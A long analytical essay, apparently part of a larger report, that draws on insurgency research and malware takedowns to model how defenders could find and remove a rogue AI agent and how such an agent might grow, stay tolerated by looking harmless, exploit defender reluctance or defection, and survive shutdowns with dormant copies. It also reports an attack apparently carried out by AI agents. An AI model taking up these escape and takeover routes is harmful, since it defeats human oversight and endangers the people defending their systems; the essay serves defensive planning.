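
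The first objection weakens Mack's claim that we can infer a state's interests from its strength. It does less damage to the rest of his theory, because he also says that what matters is what the war's opponents *believe* is at stake. He also has a partial answer to the objection about the trend. Many of the peoples whom Europeans conquered in the nineteenth century fought them in open battle and lost before opposition could develop in Europe. The Boer War and the Irish rebellion lasted longer, and both divided opinion in Britain. But this answer makes the outcome depend on how the weak side chose to fight, which is Arreguín-Toft's point.

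### Democracies and war aims

Most of the strong sides in Mack's examples were democracies, so dictatorships might have done better. Gil Merom's book *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) develops this idea using France's war in Algeria, Israel's in Lebanon and America's in Vietnam. Merom argues that a strong side can usually win if it is brutal enough. But in a democracy, he argues, the educated middle class objects to the brutality, and also to the higher casualties that soldiers suffer when the army is less brutal. His premise that brutality works is doubtful, since the best evidence from Vietnam suggests that bombing villages strengthened the insurgents.

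In *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, Lyall (2010) points out that most research on the question had examined only democracies, so it could not show that autocracies did any better. When he compared democracies with similar autocracies, he found that the democracies did no worse.

Portugal shows how a dictatorship can give up a war. Public protest was impossible there, and the government was still fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau long after Britain and France had left most of Africa. But Mack noticed that the Portuguese elite was divided, because younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and the wars hindered this. In April 1974, officers tired of the wars overthrew the government, and by the end of 1975 the African colonies were independent. The Soviet Union, which had no free press or elections when it invaded Afghanistan, also withdrew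 without winning.

In a 2007 article, Patricia Sullivan explains strong sides' defeats by their war aims. A government can expel an army from a province or overthrow a regime by force alone. In 1991, for example, American-led forces expelled Iraq's army from Kuwait in about six weeks, and Iraq's consent hardly mattered. But getting people to stop rebelling or accept a new constitution requires their compliance. Before a war, a strong side can estimate fairly well whether it has enough force, but it can't easily tell how much its opponent will endure. It is therefore more likely to underestimate the lives and money a war will take when its aim depends on the opponent's compliance, and to quit when the real toll becomes clear.

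### The Taliban's return

The American war in Afghanistan fits Sullivan's account well. Removing the Taliban government took about two months in 2001. The United States later aimed to build an Afghan state that could govern without foreign troops. That goal depended on the cooperation of many Afghans, and the United States did not reach it in twenty years.

Mack's account fits Afghanistan less well. He expected mounting losses to force a withdrawal, but American losses had been falling. More than 400 American soldiers died in combat there in 2010, compared with about twenty or fewer each year from 2015 to 2020. No protest movement like that of the Vietnam years appeared. Successive presidents wanted to leave mainly because they saw little to gain by staying, which suggests that a strong side with little at stake may leave a war even when its losses have become fairly low.

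In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its troops within 14 months. The Afghan government took no part. President Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul nine days later.

The United States had conceded a withdrawal, but the Taliban still had to defeat the Afghan government to take power. On paper the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, against perhaps 75,000 full-time Taliban fighters. Its real strength was much lower, because commanders drew pay for soldiers who did not exist. Its air force relied on American contractors to maintain the aircraft, and the contractors left with the troops. Many garrisons negotiated a surrender because they expected the government to fall whatever they did. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction later judged that the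 decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the most important cause of the collapse.

The Taliban could win without growing as large as the Afghan army. They had to survive until the army's sponsor, the United States, left, and then advance quickly enough that each surrender encouraged the next.

### Mao's three stages

Mao set out the second route in *On Protracted War*, a series of 1938 lectures on how China could defeat Japan. In the first stage, the enemy attacks and the weak side gives ground to preserve its forces. In the second, the enemy no longer has enough troops to advance and must guard what it holds, while the weak side wears it down and builds up its own strength. In the third, the weak side counter-attacks and retakes the country. Mao gave guerrillas the main role only in the second stage, although later writers often describe the stages as guerrilla war that grows into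 conventional war. In the first stage, he expected regular units to do most of the fighting, by moving fast and avoiding fixed positions.

A movement that enters the third stage too early can lose badly. Vo Nguyen Giap, the Vietnamese communist commander, attacked French positions in the Red River delta in early 1951, lost thousands of men and went back to smaller operations. The Greek communists made a similar mistake and never recovered.

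The Chinese communists had roughly 50,000 troops in 1937, when they made a truce with the government to fight Japan. Their army then doubled about every two years, reaching about 1.2 million by mid-1946, when full civil war resumed. The government had 4.3 million. Japan had unintentionally helped the communists a great deal. Japanese armies drove the government out of China's richest provinces and destroyed many of its best divisions, while the communists organised villages behind the Japanese lines.

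Over the next two years, according to figures largely from communist records, the communist army grew to 2.8 million and the government's shrank to about 3.65 million. The government's numerical advantage fell from 3.6:1 to 1.3:1. In proportional terms, communist growth accounts for about five-sixths of that change and government losses for the rest, though many of the new communist soldiers were government troops who had surrendered or changed sides. Then, in three campaigns between September 1948 and January 1949, the government lost about 1.5 million soldiers. By that time inflation had made its currency nearly worthless, and whole units were defecting. The communists had grown enough to win large battles, but the government's collapse probably saved them years of fighting.

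Rebels in Balcells and Kalyvas's data won conventional civil wars far more often than guerrilla ones, which gives some support to Mao's view that a weak side must eventually fight openly. But this doesn't show that a typical guerrilla band would improve its chances by fighting openly, because rebel groups in conventional wars tend to be much larger, and many of them never passed through a guerrilla stage. Some were factions of a national army that had split. In Libya in 2011, outside support, including NATO aircraft, allowed the rebels to match the government's forces within months.

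### The fall of Assad

The Syrian rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 never matched his army in nominal strength. By 2020 the government, with help from Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters, had confined its main opponents to north-west Syria. Russia and Turkey then agreed a ceasefire there. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist movement that had grown out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, governed most of Idlib province, raised taxes and trained its fighters into something closer to a regular army. On 27 November 2024 it attacked with several allied groups. The rebels held most of Aleppo within three days and entered Damascus on 8 December.

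The years of preparation mattered, but the rebels were able to end a war that had lasted since 2011 with a twelve-day offensive largely because Assad's side had weakened. They attacked with a few tens of thousands of fighters, and their numbers had not multiplied since the ceasefire. Syrian soldiers earned so little that many had left or taken other work. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had just inflicted heavy losses on Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that had supplied some of Assad's best troops. After Aleppo fell, most of the Syrian army gave way without a serious battle.

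The collapse of Assad's army and its sponsors therefore probably explains most of the rebels' speed, and perhaps their victory. But the rebels still had to be ready for it. The army had been weak for years, yet nobody had taken Damascus, because no organised force had tested how many soldiers would fight. Of the three movements, the Chinese communists came closest to following Mao's stages. The Taliban and the Syrian rebels stopped growing well short of parity, and won because most of the troops opposing them would not fight.

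### Opponents who cannot leave

Defenders against a rogue AI agent are more like the Rhodesian settlers than the French government. They can't withdraw from their own computer networks, and if they thought the agent might overpower them, they would see their survival as at stake. The agent may have less at stake than an insurgent does, because it can lose a copy without losing the war. Such a contest reverses Mack's asymmetry, so the defenders should be the more determined side.

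Sullivan's argument also favours the defenders. They can delete a program without its consent, whereas a government fighting insurgents usually wants the insurgents' supporters to accept its rule. But they need an uncooperative country's compliance to delete copies on machines there, and they may badly misjudge what it would take to get it.

All of this assumes that defenders recognise the threat. In Mack's theory, people put a war ahead of everything else only when they believe their survival is at stake, and a rogue agent might instead seem too small to bother with. Companies already tolerate some fraud and spam because removing the last of it would cost more than it saved, and defenders might treat a few copies of the agent on forgotten servers the same way.

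The threat could also be ambiguous. An agent that has exceeded its instructions may be rogue or merely faulty, and a company that sells the model has a strong reason to prefer the second explanation. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, suggests that even if people learned that some AI systems were seeking independence and gathering resources, the full scale of the danger could easily remain unclear. People would then disagree about how much disruption to accept in searching for those systems.

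Or the agent might be useful to the people hosting it, who would then lose income by reporting it. Some people could also object to deleting it on moral grounds, as Karnofsky anticipates when he discusses whether AI systems should have rights. Mack found that moral objections to a war gain force when the enemy is an obvious underdog and the nation is in no danger. Both conditions seem to hold for a small, quiet agent.

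An agent might instead try to do so much damage during the search that the defenders decided it wasn't worth continuing, but damage on that scale would probably convince them that the stakes were high.

An agent would benefit from being tolerated, since nobody would be trying to remove it. But toleration would depend on the agent appearing harmless, and that would be harder to believe each time it grew. A rogue agent that wanted to take power would at some point have to give up the protection of looking small. The Syrian rebels managed this, but they had a ceasefire line, a friendly neighbour and a collapsing opponent.

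### How long it would take to draw level

Suppose that a rogue agent starts with one ten-thousandth of the defenders' compute and that both sides' compute grows at a steady rate. To draw level, the agent has to double its share relative to the defenders about 13.3 times, because 2 multiplied by itself 13.3 times is about 10,000. If the agent's compute doubles *a* times a year and the defenders' doubles *d* times a year, it draws level after

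log₂(10,000) ÷ (a − d) years.

An agent that doubles its compute every three months has a = 4. If the defenders double theirs every year, d = 1, so the agent gains three doublings a year on them and catches up in about 4.4 years. The rate *a* has to be the agent's net growth, counted as copies made minus copies lost, as in the previous section.

The result is very sensitive to both rates. The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, faster than the yearly doubling in the example, so the last column shows the result if the defenders sustain that rate.

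| The agent's compute doubles every | Defenders' compute doubles yearly | Defenders' compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 6 months | 13 years | 32 years |
| 9 months | 40 years | Never |
| 12 months | Never | Never |

If both sides grow at the same rate, *a* − *d* is zero and the agent never catches up. After ten years it would have far more compute than it began with, but still one ten-thousandth as much as the defenders. It can catch up only by growing faster than the defenders for long enough to close that gap.

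The agent would also become very hard to overlook. Suppose the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025 was roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. An agent that started with one ten-thousandth of that, about 1,400, and doubled it every three months would have about 358,000 after two years. These would draw some 250 megawatts, as much as a large data centre, but the agent would still have less than 1 percent of the defenders' compute. By the time it caught up, it would need about 300 million H100-equivalents, far more than forgotten servers and stolen accounts could supply. It would have to own factories and power stations, or control the people who did.

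However, the agent may not need to match everything the defenders own. The United States lost in Vietnam after committing only a small fraction of its resources. If defenders devoted only 1 percent of their compute to stopping the agent, it would start with one hundredth of the compute it faced and would match it after 6.6 net doublings, or 2.2 years in the first example. But defenders who see the agent growing can raise that share to 10 percent much faster than they could build new data centres, so the agent would benefit from their reluctance only while they underestimated it.

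The agent could also match the defenders' compute without matching their power, because they have armies, courts and the ability to cut cables, and it starts with none of these. But it might use its compute better than they do, or find that many of the systems working for them would not oppose it, as the Taliban found with Afghan garrisons. The example shows only how long the agent would take to overcome its disadvantage in compute.

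### Can defenders copy the agent's strategy?

Whether *a* could stay above *d* for years is close to a question AI researchers have argued about since 2019. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) considers a world with both aligned AI, which tries to do what its users want, and unaligned AI, which doesn't. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much.

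The name comes from game theory. In some two-player games, such as Hex, an extra move can never hurt. So the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy.

If the assumption holds, an agent with one ten-thousandth of the compute should end up with about one ten-thousandth of the influence. Any method the agent found for earning money, designing chips or writing more efficient software would also be available to the defenders' aligned AI, so both would grow at the same rate. The defenders would do even better if they found and removed some of the agent's copies.

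In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai doubts that an aligned AI could copy every strategy, because he sees a basic conflict between respecting users' judgement and winning a long competition. People make mistakes about what would serve their long-term goals. An AI that defers to those mistakes will compete less well than one that pursues a goal directly, and an unaligned AI could exploit the difference. People may also fail to understand a complex or subtle strategy, and then their AI can't adopt it while still following their wishes.

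Christiano replied that users don't have to choose the strategy. They could ask their AI to acquire resources and keep those resources under their control, then decide later how to use them. The AI would use everything its unaligned rivals knew to judge which resources were valuable. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described AI systems with much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. Dai suspected him of using "short-term preferences" in a narrow sense when he argued for safety and in a broad sense when he argued for competitiveness. Christiano said he had meant the preferences that people would have after reflection. Other participants still found this confusing, and one listed six things that the term could mean.

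They also disagreed about how much it matters that some AI systems may care more than people do about the distant future. Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage. Dai thought that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the future could hold. Christiano shared a related worry that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

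Whether an advantage is one-time or lasting matters a great deal to an agent that starts with very little. Suppose that human mistakes make the defenders' compute worth only a tenth as much. This removes 3.3 of the 13.3 doublings the agent needs to catch up, but if both sides then grow at the same rate, it never makes up the other ten. A lasting advantage in growth rate eventually closes any gap, but an agent that doubled every ten months against defenders who doubled every twelve would need about 66 years to close the full gap. Dai's objection is therefore much more serious if unaligned AI already has a third of the compute than if it has a ten-thousandth.

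The analogy with Hex is also imperfect because Hex players want the same thing and can make the same moves. People need food, clean air and a working society, while an AI agent needs only machines and power. An agent willing to release a dangerous disease would therefore have a threat that its opponents could not usefully copy, since the disease would hurt them and not the agent. Defenders with 10,000 times the compute could use much of it for protection, but they would have to defend many places, and the agent could choose one to attack.

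### Karnofsky's argument

Cold Takes reaches a much more alarming conclusion from assumptions that look modest. Karnofsky supposes only that AI systems can do what a skilled person can do from a computer, setting aside the idea of a superintelligence that invents unimaginable weapons. He then asks how many such systems there would be.

In his illustration, training such a system takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That number of copies equals roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks that if they all acted together against people, they could secure some machines against shutdown and eventually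 overpower everyone else.

This argument mostly does not concern an agent with few resources. The hundreds of millions of copies exist because a company has built and paid for them. They begin as a large share of the defenders' strength and then change sides, so they have no gap of 10,000 to 1 to close. The nearest historical parallel is the defection of government troops in China, Afghanistan and Syria. Karnofsky makes a similar comparison when he considers whether there would be warning signs, noting that people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to act together and succeed.

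He does discuss a small start in an appendix. In that scenario, people have been cautious and confined human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI that got free could make a few copies of itself, find human helpers, earn money and rent more machines, and it would face little competition from other AI for any of these.

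Christiano and Karnofsky disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they assume different things about the AI systems on the defenders' side.

| | Christiano | Karnofsky: AI in wide use | Karnofsky: AI scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The defenders' AI is aligned and about as capable as the agent | AIs have the skills of able people, and most act together against people | The free AI has the skills of an able person, and defenders have few AIs of their own |
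| Speed | Defenders can grow as fast as the agent | Hundreds of millions of copies exist early, and their numbers keep rising | The agent grows fast by using compute on which nobody runs AI |
| Restraint | Defenders let their AI compete for resources | People deploy AI throughout the economy | People hold AI back, and the agent does not |

The argument that a small agent could win is weakest on how fast it could grow. A company that finds a profitable use for AI can buy chips openly, borrow money and hire engineers, while an agent doing the same work has to hide its identity. Later models may be better at earning money than those of early 2026, but the agent's competitors would be using the same models. To grow faster than the AI industry for years, the agent would need an advantage that the industry could not buy or copy.

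A rogue agent would be most likely to outgrow the defenders if they restrained their own use of AI. If governments responded to the agent by shutting down AI systems everywhere, they would stop most ordinary growth in AI and probably find some of the agent's copies. But they would also switch off the systems that could help find the rest, and leave a lot of compute idle. Any surviving copies would face weaker competition, so the agent could grow faster than the defenders even if it grew slowly. A general shutdown would therefore be safest if the defenders also guarded the idle machines and used the time to search.

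## How stronger sides defeat hidden opponents

Strong sides won more than 70 percent of the asymmetric wars on Arreguín-Toft's list, and governments won about two-thirds of the guerrilla civil wars that Balcells and Kalyvas studied. Researchers largely agree that winning governments cut insurgents off from recruits, money and weapons, but they disagree about whether those governments also had to win public support. Defenders of computer networks can draw on only a few campaigns against malicious software, some exercises and several proposals that nobody has tried.

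### What winning governments had in common

*Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) compares all 71 insurgencies that ended between 1944 and 2010. The RAND researchers wrote a history of each war, divided it into phases and recorded which practices the government used in each. Their main analysis covers 59 of the wars. In most of the other twelve, a colonial or white-minority government was defending a kind of rule that was ending almost everywhere, and the researchers doubted that better methods would have saved it.

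Governments won slightly under half of the 59 cases, compared with the two-thirds that Balcells and Kalyvas report. The rate is lower partly because the RAND list includes insurgents who became strong enough to fight openly. No government won unless its forces could overpower the insurgents and make them fight as guerrillas, according to the study's lead author, Christopher Paul, in *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (The Strategist, 2013). Several governments lacked this ability at first and acquired it later.

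Three other conditions held in every government victory and never occurred together in a defeat. The government's forces adapted to their opponents, the government and its troops showed they were committed to winning, and they reduced the insurgents' supply of fighters, money and equipment. The quality of the government's forces mattered more than their size. Foreign troops made little difference overall, since governments that had them won 14 of 28 wars.

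Tangible support also mattered more than popularity. In an earlier study of 30 of these wars, RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010) found that insurgents with popular support could usually get what they needed, and those without it could not. When insurgents had only one of the two, the outcome depended on whether they had tangible support. A popular movement could therefore lose if it ran out of supplies. Governments have cut supplies by persuading local people to stop providing them, guarding borders and putting diplomatic pressure on sponsors.

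The RAND studies cast doubt on repression. In the earlier study, repression often gave the government the upper hand for a while, but most of those phases came in wars it eventually lost, as in Somalia, Burundi, Tajikistan and Kosovo. In the larger study, governments that relied mainly on force won 32 percent of their wars, while those that tried from early on to remove people's reasons for rebelling won 73 percent, whether or not they also used heavy force.

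The perfect match between the three conditions and victory is a little suspicious. The researchers tested 24 ideas about counterinsurgency, which give 2,024 possible sets of three, but even with that many sets, chance alone would be very unlikely to separate the wins from the losses in 59 wars without an error. More likely, the conditions partly describe victory. An army that has cut off its opponent's supplies has already achieved much of what it needs to win, and a researcher who knows that a government won may be quicker to call it adaptable or committed. The same concern applies to *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012), which found that the balance of good and bad practices correctly sorted all 30 of the earlier wars into wins and losses. These studies are therefore better at showing what a winning campaign looks like than which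 practice to start with.

### Reform, or force and deals?

The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton argues that governments defeat insurgents by methods that are harsher and less demanding than reform. Her book *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021) examines six campaigns that she counts as government successes, in Malaya, Greece, the Philippines, Oman, El Salvador and Turkey. Western officers have often presented several of these as models of reform defeating rebellion. In her account, the governments made deals with rival elites, such as local strongmen and rebel commanders, who brought fighters and information. They controlled civilians by force to keep food and recruits from reaching the insurgents, and they kept attacking the insurgents until they could no longer threaten the state.

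In Malaya, the British moved about half a million people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages and rationed their food. Hazelton argues that this broke the insurgency before most of the promised reforms took effect. In the Omani province of Dhofar, the sultan paid rebels to change sides and organised them into militias that knew the mountains. In Greece, the war displaced about 700,000 people, roughly a tenth of the population, many of them because the army emptied mountain villages. Emptying the villages deprived the communists of food, recruits and information well before Tito closed Yugoslavia's border.

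Hazelton considers all six campaigns successful, so they can't show whether losing governments used the same methods. Record's study of insurgent victories has the same weakness in reverse. Hazelton's choice of cases is easier to defend, though, because she picked several that her opponents regard as their best evidence. If reform came late or barely happened even in those cases, it probably didn't win those wars. El Salvador is a weaker example, because the war ended in a 1992 peace agreement that turned the guerrillas into a legal party, which won the presidency in 2009.

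Hazelton and the RAND researchers agree about cutting off supplies. They disagree about the 73 percent, and the RAND data can't settle it, because governments facing a weak insurgency may find it easier to offer reforms. Defenders against a rogue AI agent can largely set this dispute aside, since few people would need persuading not to support one. But they would need the kind of deals Hazelton describes, because the owners of data centres, networks and software control most of what an agent would need, and no government commands all of them.

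### Cutting down the forest

Russia conquered Chechnya, in the part of the Murid War described earlier, through a brutal campaign that deprived its opponents of cover and food. In 1845, a Russian army under Prince Vorontsov marched through the forest to Dargo, the capital of the resistance leader Shamil. Shamil had burned it before the Russians arrived, and they lost more than 3,000 men killed or wounded during the expedition.

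Vorontsov then changed his method. Each winter, when bare trees gave less cover, his soldiers cut wide lanes through the forest and built forts along them. They also burned villages and destroyed grain and hay. Chechens living in the cleared areas had to settle within range of Russian guns or move into the mountains, where food was much scarcer. Shamil lost both the forest that had hidden his fighters and the lowlands that had supplied much of his food.

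The felling took over a decade, and other changes helped end the war. Russia could send more troops after the Crimean War ended in 1856. A new commander, Prince Baryatinsky, offered money and pardons to Shamil's deputies, and many of them deserted. This fits Hazelton's theory well. Shamil surrendered in 1859.

Nobody kept a reliable count of the Chechens who died from the fighting, hunger and disease. In 1865, more than 20,000 Chechens left for the Ottoman Empire, and many died on the journey or soon after. Those who stayed rebelled again in 1877.

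The campaign worked where the bombing of Vietnamese hamlets backfired, probably because Shamil could no longer protect or feed the people who might have joined him. If RAND is right that most repressive phases preceded a defeat, the campaign was also an exception. Defenders of computer networks can likewise remove an opponent's cover, but without the cruelty, by finding forgotten servers, fixing known flaws and requiring data centres to know who is using their processors.

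### Conficker: control without a cure

The campaign against Conficker shows how much defenders can achieve when nobody is in charge. Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, so it spread among machines whose owners hadn't installed the fix. At its peak it had infected an estimated 5 million to more than 10 million computers.

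Every day, machines infected with the Conficker worm calculated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions from the worm's creators. Security researchers worked out the calculation and registered the addresses first, so the machines contacted the researchers' computers and received no instructions. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies, universities and ICANN, which coordinates internet names, formed the Conficker Working Group to do this systematically.

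The authors responded within weeks with a new version that, from 1 April, would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over the national domains of more than 100 countries. The group had no authority over the organisations that run those domains, so it had to persuade them one by one, and nearly all agreed to block the addresses. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April, the authors used this route to install spam software and fake antivirus programs on some machines.

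The working group later concluded that it had largely kept the worm's authors from using it but had failed to clean the infected computers. Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that the worm was still on nearly a million machines six years after the group took over the addresses, and long after its authors had abandoned it. National programmes to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Some internet providers had apparently decided that a worm nobody controlled was not worth the trouble. If infections peaked at 8 million, they halved only about every two years, even though nobody was trying to maintain the worm.

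### Emotet: seizure and removal

Police went further against Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. American investigators counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021, police from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of several hundred servers at the same time. Ukrainian police also arrested two suspected operators. The seizure took a few days and followed nearly two and a half years of investigation by German police, who had started in August 2018.

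The police now controlled the servers that sent commands to infected machines. They used these servers to send an update that disconnected each machine from the criminals and, on 25 April 2021, removed Emotet from it. Owners did not have to do anything, which avoided the problem that had defeated the Conficker group. But the police had changed software on computers in many countries without asking the owners, and lawyers disagreed about whether they were entitled to do so.

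Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months after the seizure. Its operators rebuilt it with the help of another criminal network, TrickBot, which still had access to infected machines. By March 2022 the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 new infections. That was roughly 8 percent of the earlier total, so the seizure did lasting damage, but it left in place people who could rebuild the program.

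### Malware that cannot reason

Conficker could change its behaviour only when its creators wrote a new version, but an AI agent might notice that a method had stopped working and try another within minutes. Cutting a rogue agent off from its creators would achieve little, since it takes no orders from them. A Conficker machine that received no instructions mostly sat idle, whereas a copy of an agent that lost contact with the others could carry on alone. The police could remove Emotet with an update because its copies accepted updates from whoever controlled the servers. An agent might refuse such an update or anticipate it.

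In other respects, ordinary malware is harder to remove than a rogue AI agent would be. Conficker survived for years on old home computers because it needed almost nothing from them and their owners never noticed it. Few of those machines could have run a capable AI model. Internet providers also ignored Conficker because it had become harmless. They would have less reason to ignore an agent that could still act.

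Both campaigns show how slow cooperation can be. The Conficker group needed more than 100 registries, and the Emotet investigators needed police from eight countries. In both cases the defenders knew what they were fighting and were confident that people were behind it.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

American officials and analysts have rehearsed a case in which defenders did not know this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND held over two months from the spring of 2025. In each, 11 to 14 participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

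In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

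Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined their response in the second. Participants in all four exercises said a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI would help, and the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

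A week of uncertainty is realistic, since nine days passed between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. Investigators without OpenAI's access to the machines and records might need longer.

Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. They settled on strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all. Most of the systems belong to private companies, and many come from abroad. Some participants wanted physical off switches built into machines, because an agent that controlled the software could disable a software switch. Others worried that putting off switches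 in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

Many participants in the exercise thought that an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible. They were reacting to a scenario that assumed the agents had already spread widely. The exercise did not cover how the agents obtained enough hardware or why nobody noticed them sooner. The participants' pessimism is therefore a reason to prepare early and catch an agent while it is small, but it is not evidence about how likely an agent is to spread that far.

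The exercises also could not test whether a response would work. Smith and colleagues designed them to reveal what officials would want to know and have. Their most useful finding is that there is no means of selective shutdown, which would be a problem even in a much milder crisis.

### Proposals for a global emergency

Two recent papers consider what governments could do once an agent has spread. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looks only at measures that might work worldwide, that the United States could take quickly and alone, and that a catastrophic threat might justify. He leaves out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes them and asks how severe the response should be. The table compares the main proposals by how well each separates the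 agent from everyone else.

| Measure | Selectivity | Main cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one data centre | High, if defenders know where the agent is | That facility's customers lose service | Copies may exist elsewhere |
| AI that hunts the agent | High in principle | Defenders could lose control of it | A controllable hunter may be too weak |
| Programs that compete for processors | Low | Legitimate users lose computing time | The agent may defeat them |
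| Shutting down the internet | Very low | Finance, emergency services and industry fail | The agent may find other routes |
| Electromagnetic pulse | None within the area hit | Power grids fail, and other states may retaliate | Buildings may shield the agent's hardware |
| Replacing hardware | Low | New equipment, and a long wait without the old | Governments are unlikely to do it |

The most destructive of these is an electromagnetic pulse, created by exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would cut the strength of the pulse inside it tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could easily mistake the explosions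 for the start of a war. He concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

No single organisation can shut down the internet. The United States has the most influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's central servers are based there. If all twelve stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day. But people need the names far more than software does, and an agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Blocking the routes that traffic takes would require control of large network companies, most of which are probably outside the United States. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but many private links would remain.

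Vermeer points out that an internet shutdown would only contain the agent. People would still have to find and remove it, without the internet to coordinate their work. The shutdown would also interfere with security updates and information sharing between defenders, the two most effective tools against Conficker and Emotet.

Defenders might instead release what Vermeer calls "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the agent's machines and use up its processing time, much as an invasive species uses up another's food. These programs would not need to recognise the agent, but they would slow down any machine they reached. They would also have to change rapidly to keep up with the agent. Defenders could build in a way to stop them afterwards, but the agent might be able to use it too, so defenders could end up having to remove the programs as well as the agent.

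A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the agent and delete it. Vermeer's main doubt is that a hunter may need as much independence as the agent to keep up with it, and defenders might then lose control of the hunter. But he notes that a hunter could use whole data centres while the agent had to scavenge for hardware. This advantage would be very large against an agent with few resources. If the hunter had 100,000 H100s and the agent had 1,000, defenders could accept a much less efficient hunter in exchange for keeping it under control. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative.

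### Matching the response to the threat

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 affects a single facility at most. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or dividing a network into isolated parts. Class 2 shuts down infrastructure as basic as electricity, which could endanger billions of people. He proposes that governments use a class of response only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the response would.

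This rule needs an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a rogue agent is behind an attack, and that a shutdown would stop such an agent half the time. The shutdown then has a 10 percent chance of stopping a rogue agent, so it is worthwhile only if the damage it would prevent by succeeding is at least ten times the damage it would cause. If officials become 80 percent sure, the ratio falls to 2.5. Better attribution would therefore make it easier to tell whether drastic measures are justified. Gruetzemacher's framework deliberately leaves out how to detect an incident and verify its cause, which he lists as a limitation.

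For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt a falling stock market or shut down a nuclear reactor. They respond to what a system is doing before anyone has established why, so they could have helped in the first turn of the RAND exercises. Companies could install them now without much political difficulty. Deliberate resistance calls for an escalating series of measures, each kept in place until defenders have verified that it worked.

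Containing an agent and removing it are separate tasks in this framework. An agent might leave dormant copies that restart when defenders reconnect the network, so if they lifted the restrictions too early, they would have to contain it again. Something similar but simpler happened when the Emotet malware returned through TrickBot. Gruetzemacher would use hunting programs for removal, because they are too slow to stop an emergency but might clear out what remains afterward.

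Replacing the computers and network equipment would give defenders nearly complete confidence that the agent was gone. He doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage already threatened humanity's survival. Replacing only the AI processors is more plausible. About two-thirds of the world's stock was added in 2025, so replacing it all would take about a year and a half at that year's rate of production. At $25,000 each, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $500 billion to replace. But copies of the agent stored on ordinary computers and drives would remain, and could run again on the new processors.

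Gruetzemacher puts more hope in preparation. If hospitals, food supplies and power grids could survive a shutdown, leaders would be more willing to order one, and an agent would have more reason to expect one. He also wants engineers to design emergency controls that no software can override, such as physical switches at power stations. He admits that he says little about international coordination, although no single government could reach an agent spread across several countries.

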